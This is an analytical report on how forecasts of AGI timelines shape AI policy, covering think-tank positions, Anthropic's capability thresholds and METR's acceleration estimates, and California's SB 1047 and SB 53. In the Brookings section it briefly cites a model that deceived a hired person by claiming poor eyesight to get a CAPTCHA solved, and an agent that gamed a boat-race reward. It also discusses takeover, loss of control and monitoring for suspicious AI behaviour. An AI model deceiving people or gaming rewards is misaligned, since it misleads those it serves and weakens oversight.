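The plan's main measure is to make all AI research public. Outsiders can then see whether a company is losing control of its systems, and dozens of other companies can catch up with the leaders, so no small group has superintelligence to itself. Openness also helps each country check that the other is complying. The plan would even permit a standoff in which each side could destroy the other's computing power. The obvious drawback is that a government that expects to win the race would have to give up the secrecy that now protects its lead.

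The group wanted readers to test the plan by trying to write a plausible story in which it succeeds. One reader objected that a government convinced of the danger might take over the AI companies, which the scenario did not consider. The dates also became a problem, because an agreement in 2029 would come up to two years too late if a superhuman researcher arrives in 2027. In November the group therefore favoured an industry-wide pause first, followed by the international agreement. Companies can stop a training run much faster than two rival governments can negotiate and verify a treaty.

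### Fast capabilities and slow institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, a category in which they include major technologies such as electricity. They reject the tendency of both optimists and pessimists to treat AI as something like a separate species. They argue that AI spreads slowly because organisations have to change before they can use it. A hospital that wants AI to diagnose patients, for example, must reorganise its work, satisfy regulators, decide who is liable for errors and persuade its doctors. After American factories first adopted electricity, large productivity gains took two to four decades to appear across the sector.

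That assumption leads to a different list of risks. If AI does harm mainly where people use it, hospitals, banks, employers and their regulators can catch much of the harm there, and they have years to learn how. The priority is to make these institutions resilient, able to withstand failures and recover from them. Good fraud controls and tested backups for the power grid help whichever model causes the trouble, and even if no AI is involved.

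The evidence on how quickly AI will be adopted is mixed. ChatGPT gained users very quickly, but signing up for a chatbot is much easier than rebuilding a company around one. Studies of Danish workers found little overall effect on the labour market by early 2024. But much more capable AI might remove some of the obstacles to its own adoption, for example by learning a firm's procedures on the job. In that case, the slow adoption of electricity would be a poor guide to how fast AI will spread.

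Slow adoption also protects less against misuse and accidents than against sudden unemployment. A criminal can use a new model without reforming an institution, and the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 did not involve a customer. Real-world obstacles still matter because a capability helps an attacker only if they can use it.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) updated the position on the same day that the AI Futures Project announced its much earlier dates. They called advanced AI transformative and took seriously the prospect that it would improve itself. But they still expected the pace of social transformation to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by progress in capabilities. They thought existing institutions provide stability but need serious reform. They described a broad portfolio of defences against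 AI risks, including alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend. They considered resilience the most neglected part of that portfolio and argued that it had to become central.

On 10 November, the two groups could have agreed that AI was improving very quickly. They disagreed about whether superintelligence would overcome the obstacles it met. Kapoor and colleagues call the belief that it would "technological determinism". Faster research inside a company cannot settle that question, which Sarma and colleagues say may remain open until far more capable systems have been tried in real organisations. If those who expect slow change are wrong, they may therefore find out late. Much of their programme would be worthwhile anyway, but it offers little help if a company loses control of a system before institutions have adapted.

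### Brookings and the claim that progress had slowed

The Brookings commentary of July 2025 clearly shows a timeline assumption deciding a risk's priority, because it accepts most of the argument that superintelligence would be dangerous. It describes an AI that collected points in a boat race by going in circles, and a language model that pretended to have poor eyesight to get a hired person to solve a CAPTCHA. It concludes that developing general intelligence would be "extremely risky" until researchers make progress on such failures. It still advises policymakers to spend most of their time on other harms, because general intelligence seemed far off.

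Brookings based that long timeline on a claim that progress had slowed. More data and computing power in training were bringing diminishing returns, it said, and GPT-4.5 was only a modest improvement. In a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. Brookings found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary human technician, and concluded that there was "plenty of time" to solve the problem of control.

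Some of Brookings's argument was reasonable in July 2025. One day earlier, METR had published a trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down, and disappointing results from pretraining had also influenced Kokotajlo. But he pushed his median forecast later by one year, while Brookings used similar evidence to call the danger remote. The survey was weaker support than it looked, because researchers who doubt that scaling alone will produce AGI may still expect it soon if they think companies will find the missing methods.

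Other measurements from that summer suggested that progress was speeding up. METR also tracks the length of the software tasks that an AI agent can complete half the time, measured by how long they take humans. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) calculated that this length had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 over the longer run. He had thought even faster progress possible, and he saw no very large jumps. By his figures, when Brookings described a slowdown, progress on these tasks was about 50% faster than the historical rate.

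The gap widened over the following months. By December the best model METR had tested could handle tasks of nearly five hours. In February 2026 OpenAI said a new programming model was its first to be "instrumental in creating itself". In November, sixteen months after the commentary, METR estimated that AI was responsible for most of a doubling in Anthropic's rate of progress.

Brookings observed that recent gains were limited to science, mathematics, logic and coding, where a computer can check the answers, but it underestimated their importance. Building better AI takes a lot of mathematics and coding, so a system can speed up AI research long before it has human-like general intelligence. Brookings also ignored the lead time when it wrote of "plenty of time", since even if AGI was ten years away, learning to control it might take longer.

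### AlgorithmWatch's case for governing present systems

AlgorithmWatch's argument would still apply if AGI were forecast to arrive much sooner, because it concerns how forecasts enter politics. Loi and colleagues write that people begin by speculating that AGI might arrive and end by taking its arrival for granted, so that all other policy has to fit around it. Governments then discuss how to align superintelligence with human values and stop asking which AI systems people want, who should build them and under what limits. AlgorithmWatch argues that AGI should be treated as one outcome that a society may choose to promote or avoid.

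Their other main objection is to false precision. Surveys collect researchers' personal judgements about an event without precedent, and advocates then treat the numbers as observed frequencies. Some multiply even a 1% chance of extinction by an almost unlimited number of future lives, and the product outweighs any harm to people alive today. Rights and dignity do not fit into such sums, so the method ignores them while appearing neutral. AlgorithmWatch adds that harms with complicated causes get too little attention. For example, human rights violations can weaken a democracy, which may then be unable to cooperate against an existential threat.

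The criticism applies to arguments that depend on very distant generations. It has less force against the case for preparing for superintelligence soon, because a 1% chance of killing everyone now alive already means an expected loss of about 80 million people. The source of the 1% is still open to objection, which is a reason to use wide ranges and check whether a decision changes within them, but not a reason to treat the chance as zero.

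AlgorithmWatch also argues that AI companies like talking about existential risk because it does not threaten their profits. That argument applies better to company-funded safety research than to the AI Futures Project's pause or Gladstone's proposed limit on training, both of which would cost the companies a great deal. Research on the dangers of future systems could still take money from work on the dangers of present ones. AlgorithmWatch notes that Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, had directed $336 million to AI safety research.

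AlgorithmWatch says it takes long-term risks seriously, and it recommends measures that do not depend on a timeline. They include assessing how systems affect fundamental rights, testing chatbots' answers to voters before elections, and investigating the working conditions of people who help train AI. This work would find many existing harms, but it would be less likely to detect a model's ability to attack computer networks or evade its developers. Detecting those abilities takes specialised tests before release, which a government following this programme would have to add.

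### RAND's advice to officials who cannot settle the dispute

In a RAND review from early 2026, Sarma and colleagues trace these positions to disagreements about whether present methods can reach AGI, how quickly AI will then improve, and how quickly it will spread through society. They cite *AI 2027* as the most detailed statement of the view that AGI could come by the early 2030s, a view that calls for urgent investment in safety. People who expect AGI after 2050 have more reason to concentrate on narrow AI and avoid preparing too early. Those who expect slow economic effects can respond to job losses as they appear, even if they think the technology will advance quickly.

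RAND argues for planning around short timelines because preparation is worth having even if it turns out to be early. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050, governments will have spent money early on technical staff and testing facilities that are useful anyway. The counterargument is that early rules can burden small companies more than large ones, concentrate power by hindering open models, and prevent defenders from using the AI tools they already have.

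The first argument is about building expertise, while the second is mostly about restricting what companies may do. An official can accept both by building expertise now and requiring stronger evidence for the restrictions. The hard cases are restrictions, such as a limit on training, that would come too late if officials waited for that evidence.

RAND recommends a different timing for each field of policy.

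| Field | When to act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | When a dangerous capability first exists, planning for the shorter plausible timelines | Being caught unprepared costs more than testing too early |
| Research, computing power and training of experts | Continuously | These take years to build, and stopping and starting is expensive |
| Help for workers | When AI measurably affects jobs or wages | Officials can observe the effects and adjust |

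RAND warns that governments must set up even retraining and benefits for workers in advance, because the laws and administration take years. Security also requires advance preparation, because an agency cannot respond to a new capability without people who can test for it. The middle row depends on the authors' aim of keeping the United States ahead. Someone who fears a race to AGI would not consider spending on computing power harmless under every timeline.

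Sarma and colleagues recommend choosing in advance which events should prompt a reassessment of plans. Their two examples are AI that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, and the substantial automation of more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise any plan that assumes AGI is distant. They also want forecasts to address policy choices, because an official who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still does not know whether a new policy would change that chance.

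RAND is more doubtful about trip wires, which would automatically set off a fixed response when a model crosses a threshold. AI had already passed professional examinations and reached top scores on tests that their designers expected to stay difficult for years, but no single milestone had dramatically changed policy. The right threshold is hard to choose beforehand, experts dispute what crossing it means, and the best response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw.

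That history can also support the opposite conclusion. Governments may have failed to react because they had not decided beforehand what they would do, as with the White House's 2016 list of milestones. A duty to reassess within 30 days and publish the result would avoid much of the problem RAND raises with automatic responses and make the warning harder to ignore.

Forecasts also affect what they predict. Moore's Law began as an observation about the number of components on a chip and became a target that the industry planned to meet. A widely shared forecast of AGI could help governments and researchers coordinate safety work, or it could lead companies to race. Pessimism about progress may reduce investment or make officials complacent. These effects make some forecasts hard to grade. The AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 assumed that nobody would slow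 down. If its warning leads companies to pause and no such researcher arrives that year, the forecast will not have been wrong.

Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the text of RAND's review, and people directed, checked and revised it. They found invented references, misattributed quotations and overconfident claims, and they verified every citation. They saw no sign that the models' errors biased the analysis in one direction, but acknowledged that different models might share blind spots. Relying on these companies' models is in tension with the review's own advice that forecasting institutions should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

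The review was soon out of date despite the faster method. It stated that models had only a limited ability to carry out complex operations on their own in sensitive fields such as cybersecurity, but about five months later OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

### Should effort go to the shortest timelines?

People who think AGI may come soon often conclude that they should plan mainly for that case, since it is the most dangerous and the world is least prepared for it. Forethought's January 2026 research note, *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, tests this by comparing how much good a given effort would do in worlds where AI fully automates AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045. The comparison sets aside how likely each world is.

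The benefit of work to prevent an AI takeover depends on how much it reduces the chance of a takeover and how good the future would be without one. The note estimates that a future without a takeover would be worth about 30–50% more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case. A few people are more likely to seize power if advanced AI arrives suddenly in 2027. That danger is lower in the United States by 2045, but the note considers China more likely to lead then and regards that as worse. If these estimates are right, someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in 2035 would have to cut it by up to about 1.5 points in 2027 to do as much good.

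The answer therefore depends on what a person can contribute. Experienced researchers who can start today may well meet that threshold, because a 2027 deadline leaves no time to train others. Donors may do better by planning for around 2035, which would leave time to found organisations and perhaps to pay for large amounts of AI labour. If a community's resources grow by 10–25% a year, as Forethought reports for the effective altruism movement, it will have two to six times as much after eight years. For work on other problems, such as preventing coups or protecting public debate, the note tentatively favours the longest timelines, because humanity is then more likely to avoid a takeover and benefit from the improvement.

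These estimates are fragile. One author puts the chance that people with good enough values would be in charge in the 2027 case at 57%, and the other puts it at 16%. Both write that they might have ranked the timelines differently on another day. AlgorithmWatch could fairly call the estimates falsely precise, though the authors say their main point is the method, not the numbers. Much of the result also depends on their judgement about China, and readers who disagree with it would rate the 2045 case more highly.

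The decision also depends on how likely each case is. Suppose a donor thinks the 2027 case is three times as likely as the 2035 one and accepts that the future is worth 50% more in the latter. Money kept for 2035 would then have to reduce the risk of takeover twice as much as money spent now to do as much good. Several years of growth could make that possible, so even the much earlier forecasts of November 2026 do not necessarily justify spending everything at once. They make a stronger case for redirecting people who already have the skills, because a researcher who spends 2027 on a ten-year project cannot recover that year.

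## Rules triggered by capability in California and at the AI companies

RAND's researchers doubted that governments could choose good trip wires in advance, but several AI companies had been using a version of them since 2023. Their rules take the form "when a model can do X, safeguard Y must be in place". *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls them "conditional, or if-then, commitments". Anthropic published its first set in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. People who expect dangerous AI in 2027 and people who expect it in 2050 can agree on such a rule because no safeguard is required until a model has the ability in question, although in practice companies still need forecasts to apply it.

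### One threshold at Anthropic, step by step

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has thresholds for two levels of help with chemical and biological weapons, for AI systems that could sabotage organisations relying on them, and for automated research. The threshold for automated research has been the hardest to define.

Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the rate it would expect without much help from AI. The rate must also be double the fastest that Anthropic sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly explain much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead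 to even faster progress.

Anthropic defines doubling the pace of progress as making two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers triple the computation they use and improve their methods enough to get three times as much from each unit of it. The combined gain is ninefold, so two years' progress is 9 × 9, or 81-fold. If computation still only triples in the accelerated year, better methods must supply the remaining factor of 27, which would normally take three years.

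In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) extends the calculation. She assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so the rate at which methods improve grows with the square root of labour. Tripling that rate with the same computing power then takes nine times the labour. She estimates that it takes four to nine times the labour when the acceleration begins and perhaps ten times later, because researchers use up the easiest improvements first. On this model, a company whose staff get twice as much done is still far from the threshold. Anthropic reworded its definition in April 2026 because readers could not tell which kind of doubling it meant.

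In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests chosen in advance, which might miss new dangers, and began requiring an argument, based on all the evidence, that a model was far enough from a capability threshold. For automated research, the evidence has included internal test suites, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Anthropic sets out its conclusions in a Risk Report every three to six months.

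**Safeguard.** Once Anthropic meets the threshold, it plans to reach an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical AI development work and uses AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic checks of its models' behaviour, and outside review of its Risk Reports. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic commits at this threshold to pursuing goals on a public roadmap. Anthropic recommends a much more demanding standard for the whole industry, which asks developers to make a strong argument that neither state-backed thieves nor their own chief executives could use their models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard alone.

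Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with a say in choosing the board. If their case for proceeding depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the trust must approve it. Crossing the threshold does not by itself stop any work. Anthropic has promised to delay development only in certain situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it.

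### Where the forecasts return

A company has to choose which abilities should have a threshold. Anthropic's original policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic reduced this to a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing, and added a threshold for the ability to do AI research. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of dangers it tracks in April 2025, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its list that September. The companies were assessing much the same technology but made different guesses about which abilities would do serious harm.

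Because safeguards take time to build, a company that wants one ready on time also has to forecast when models will become capable enough to need it. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives the target date as 1 January 2027 and the company's confidence as "moderate". Anthropic finished on 6 October, after about seven and a half months. If it had started only when a model needed this protection, the model would have lacked it for all that time. If progress were twice as fast as it used to be, models would have improved during those months as much as they once did in fifteen.

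Finally, somebody must judge whether a threshold is near. Since 2024 Anthropic has asked its testers for informal estimates of how further training and research will change their results. The phrase "observe or expect" gives forecasts a larger role, because an expectation can count as crossing the threshold.

### Anthropic's decision of November 2026

As it prepared to sell shares to the public, Anthropic announced in documents for investors that it had met the automated-research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the company's position changed.

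| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|
| August | Leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2" |
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It had failed to notice one in time before, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though this was uncertain |
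| 10 November | It had met the threshold |

The last two statements are compatible because the first was about a single model and the second was about the direction of Anthropic's research. The company said it based its decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

Anthropic had a good reason to act on an expectation. Faster research shows up in test scores only after it has produced a better model, so a company that waits for the scores will start its safeguards late. But outsiders cannot check an expectation as they can check a score, and Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. The rule was meant to avoid forecasting but took effect because of a forecast, and Anthropic published less about that forecast than think tanks usually do about theirs.

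The August figure was already close to the threshold. In the private version of that report, quoted in Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR read the private version and calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

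### METR's measurements and Google DeepMind's

METR staff had also spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, up to 29 October, examining the acceleration. They interviewed about fifteen people and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their main public evidence is an index that combines many test scores into one number. Since October 2025 Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

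Anthropic would be far below its threshold at 1.1 and well past it at 2.9. METR had further evidence, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR's staff had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious reason if acceleration is itself the danger, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's judgement. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), backed a proposal that Congress subpoena the evidence.

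Google DeepMind had reported the opposite about itself a month earlier. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reported that the company found no significant speed-up in its own progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal capability index had risen steadily. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and investment.

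Both findings can be right, because they cover different companies and use different indices. Programming is also only part of AI research, so a company can automate most of its programming and still have to wait for experiments to finish. But the disagreement makes a single rule for all companies harder to apply, because each company chooses its own baseline. Google DeepMind's position may also be changing. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the company, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in recent gains.

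### The training delay

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights, and said that no security or safety incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safeguards could keep up.

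Anthropic's plan for the threshold did not require the delay. The company had reserved the right to pause when it saw fit, and it did so. An outsider who had read its policy in July could not have predicted a delay, let alone one of six weeks.

Amodei called six weeks very substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gave the AI Futures Project's view that six weeks was a step in the right direction but far too short. Using its model, the group estimated that dangerous capabilities would be delayed by a median of only two to three days, since smaller-scale research continued. It thought making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown, and therefore an agreement with China. Amodei still considered a general halt infeasible and undesirable.

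Amodei called for legal limits on the speed of AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which followed a September essay calling for a slowdown (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). The second essay proposes five principles for legislation, including giving outside evaluators the same access as employees and setting a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (Mowshowitz, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026). Anthropic had already promised a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, as EconoTimes reported in October (*Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026).

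### Could predictive loss mark the limits?

On the day Amodei published his essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each one only after showing adequate safeguards. Such limits require a way to measure capability. The Next Web, in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested using perplexity.

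Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower numbers being better. Before each new token (a word or part of a word), the model assigns a probability to every possible token. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token, and perplexity is *e* raised to that loss. A model that always assigns the right token a probability of 1/4 has a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options.

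Loss is a useful measure because developers already calculate it during training, long before anyone can test the finished model, and because it doesn't reach a perfect score the way an exam does. It can also show when progress speeds up or slows down. From figures OpenAI published on 22 November, METR calculated that the company's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, although standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

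Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is the most serious, because reinforcement learning after pretraining can make a model much better at hacking or research without improving its prediction of ordinary text. A company could therefore stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous. Perplexity could still help as one measure among several, but someone would again have to forecast which loss corresponds to which danger.

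### How "speculative" was used in the fight over SB 1047

California had faced the same difficulties when writing legislation. In 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire outside auditors. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure.

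The debate was mainly about whether such harms were speculative. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, objected that the bill concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and neglected demonstrable ones such as discrimination and deepfakes. The computer scientist Andrew Ng dismissed the dangers as science fiction. At a conference that September, Governor Gavin Newsom also distinguished demonstrable risks from hypothetical ones, and said he could not solve for everything.

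Supporters answered that the harms were close. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies wrote to Newsom that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", including wider access to biological weapons. They wanted to legislate now because a disaster had not yet happened, while opponents gave the same reason for dealing with other harms first. "Hypothetical" was accurate in that no such disaster had occurred, but the word doesn't indicate how soon one might, and neither Lofgren nor Newsom gave a date.

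Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out large, expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe. He wanted a law informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", which amounted to asking for a better forecast. He turned to a group of experts whose leaders included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill.

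### The expert report, March and June 2025

The group published a draft of the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in March 2025 and the final version in June. In the draft, the experts called the evidence on AI's potential to help with cyberattacks and biological weapons inconclusive, but argued that policy should still address dangers nobody had yet observed, since people do not need to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great harm. They wrote that inaction would be extremely harmful if "those who speculate about the most extreme risks are right", though they were unsure whether those people were. The experts wanted policy to plan for this uncertainty, whereas SB 1047's opponents had used the speculative nature of a risk as a reason to set it aside.

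In the final version, the experts wrote that there was more evidence than in March both that models could help novices with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and that people might lose control of AI. Much of the new evidence came from the companies' own tests. In May, between the two versions, Anthropic had activated stronger protections for its model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. It did so without proof that the model had crossed the threshold for those protections, or that a novice could use it to build a weapon.

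The recommendations changed less than the evidence. Both versions favoured public disclosure, whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and incident reporting, all of which would produce better evidence. The experts considered training computation the most attractive of the cost-based measures, but thought it best combined with other measures. These recommendations work on both long and short timelines, but they offer little protection if a dangerous model arrives before the state has learned enough to restrict it.

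### What SB 53 requires

Wiener reworked a second bill, SB 53, along these lines, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | More than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning |
| Companies with the most duties | Any developer of such a model | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
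| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Scale of harm | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Changing the definitions | A state agency could update the compute threshold by regulation | A state department recommends changes to the legislature |

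SB 53's compute threshold is the same as in the federal order that Trump had revoked, and ten times higher than the European Union's. Large developers must describe the capability thresholds they use to judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe, and what they do when a model reaches a threshold. The law sets no capability thresholds itself. Large developers must also report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

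Unlike most of the EU's AI Act, SB 53 covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from such use. The law lists three ways a model could cause a catastrophe: giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, and evading its developer's or user's control. The list omits AI that speeds up AI research, although such AI could make all three happen sooner.

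Starting by 1 January 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers covered. It must consider new evidence and technical standards, so officials should at least notice if a threshold is outdated. But only the legislature can change the definitions, and at Anthropic's current pace, a one-year wait may allow as much progress as two years did at the old rate.

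### Who writes and interprets the thresholds?

Companies that set their own thresholds can also move them. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could deploy or even store a model only if the model was far enough from the thresholds or had the required safeguards. Anthropic dropped that rule in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz replied that the change broke promises many people had relied on to make important decisions.

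Anthropic argues that a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to careless ones. That may be true, but it was just as foreseeable in 2023, and it weakens an if-then promise just when the promise becomes hard to keep. The company then rewrote its automated-research threshold in April and again in July. Under the July version, AI could be greatly speeding up research without meeting the threshold if other factors were slowing progress by as much. The stated reason is sensible, because the rule is meant to catch runaway acceleration. But a company should not be the only judge of such a change four months before it announces that it has met the threshold.

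In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report and found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion on automated research. METR criticised the staff survey and noted that the argument overlooked a large acceleration short of full automation. Anthropic reported such an acceleration in November. The company's policy now requires an outside review when a report covers models past this threshold and redacts important evidence. Anthropic's trust must approve the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in the company.

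SB 53 adds a legal penalty for breaking a published framework, so a company that weakens its promises must do so openly, publishing and explaining any significant change within 30 days. But Anthropic handles SB 53 in a separate compliance document, so breaking a promise that appears only in its Responsible Scaling Policy may not break California's law. A company can also avoid a penalty by promising little. Companies still write their own promises, although the White House Accord's auditors may check whether they keep them.

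### When tests fall behind the models

A capability threshold is useful only if a test can show whether a model has reached it, and tests become less precise as models improve. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that by December the best model would succeed half the time on software tasks that take an expert about 24 hours. By early March a new model was already at about 12 hours, but so few long tasks were left to test it on that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). A rule triggered at 40 hours, a working week, would have been useless that month because nobody could tell whether the model had reached that level.

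METR had a similar problem in its studies of programmers. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes new data on how much AI speeds up their work, but METR's randomised trial had become unreliable, partly because developers no longer wanted to do some of their work without AI. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving fast and getting harder to measure.

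Defenders of thresholds can reply that a company can act before it has a clear result, either when it can no longer rule out the danger, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, or when it expects the danger soon, as it did in November. Both approaches shift the burden of proof towards showing that a model is safe, and both will sometimes produce false alarms. In the March example, a company that acted on the top of the range would have put its safeguards in place immediately, perhaps months too early. One that waited until the bottom of the range passed 40 hours could have trained and released several more models first.

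## Whether timeline assumptions cause the choice of risks

Policy analysts who expect advanced AI to arrive late tend to concentrate on present harms, while those who expect it soon tend to worry about catastrophe. This pattern doesn't prove that timeline assumptions cause the choice of risks. A ministry may choose the risks it wants to work on and then cite whichever forecast supports that choice, or a third factor may explain both.

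### Rival explanations and how to tell them apart

The most obvious alternative explanation is an institution's mandate. A commission that Congress created to watch China will probably name China as the main danger, whatever date it expects for AGI. Lobbying can also affect which harms a law covers, as companies hoped when they pressed the EU to regulate uses of AI instead of models. Visible incidents may also direct attention to particular risks. Stix and Maas, writing before ChatGPT, thought that scandals had played a key role in AI policy. They cite the protests against discriminatory algorithms in Britain's visa system, a law on software that analyses job interviews, and a California law that requires bots to identify themselves. Legislators could respond to such concerns without a timeline forecast.

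The shock of ChatGPT could have changed both forecasts and priorities without either causing the other. For example, an impressive product can shorten a minister's timeline and also change the minister's priorities by alarming voters. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) uses similar reasoning against the claim that talk of extinction drove investment in AI. It offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made people worry about extinction.

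News coverage supports this explanation. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), two people classified 400 sentences about danger, half from before ChatGPT's release and half from after. The share that presented AI as the source of the danger rose from about a third to about two-thirds. Mentions of vague, general threats roughly doubled, but much of the increase came from specific abuses such as fraud. A shorter AGI timeline would not by itself make journalists write more about fraud.

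Four comparisons help to separate the explanations:

- If an institution's forecast changes but its priorities stay the same, the forecast was probably not driving them.
- If its priorities change without a new forecast, something else was responsible.
- If both change, the forecast can be the cause only if it changed first.
- If two institutions share a forecast but fear different things, the difference must come from their mandates, their values or the pressure on them.

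The first comparison works only when the new date crosses the planning horizon. An agency that plans ten years ahead has little reason to reorder its list when the expected date moves from three years away to six. How carefully authors check a forecast is another clue, because anyone who really relies on a date has a reason to check it.
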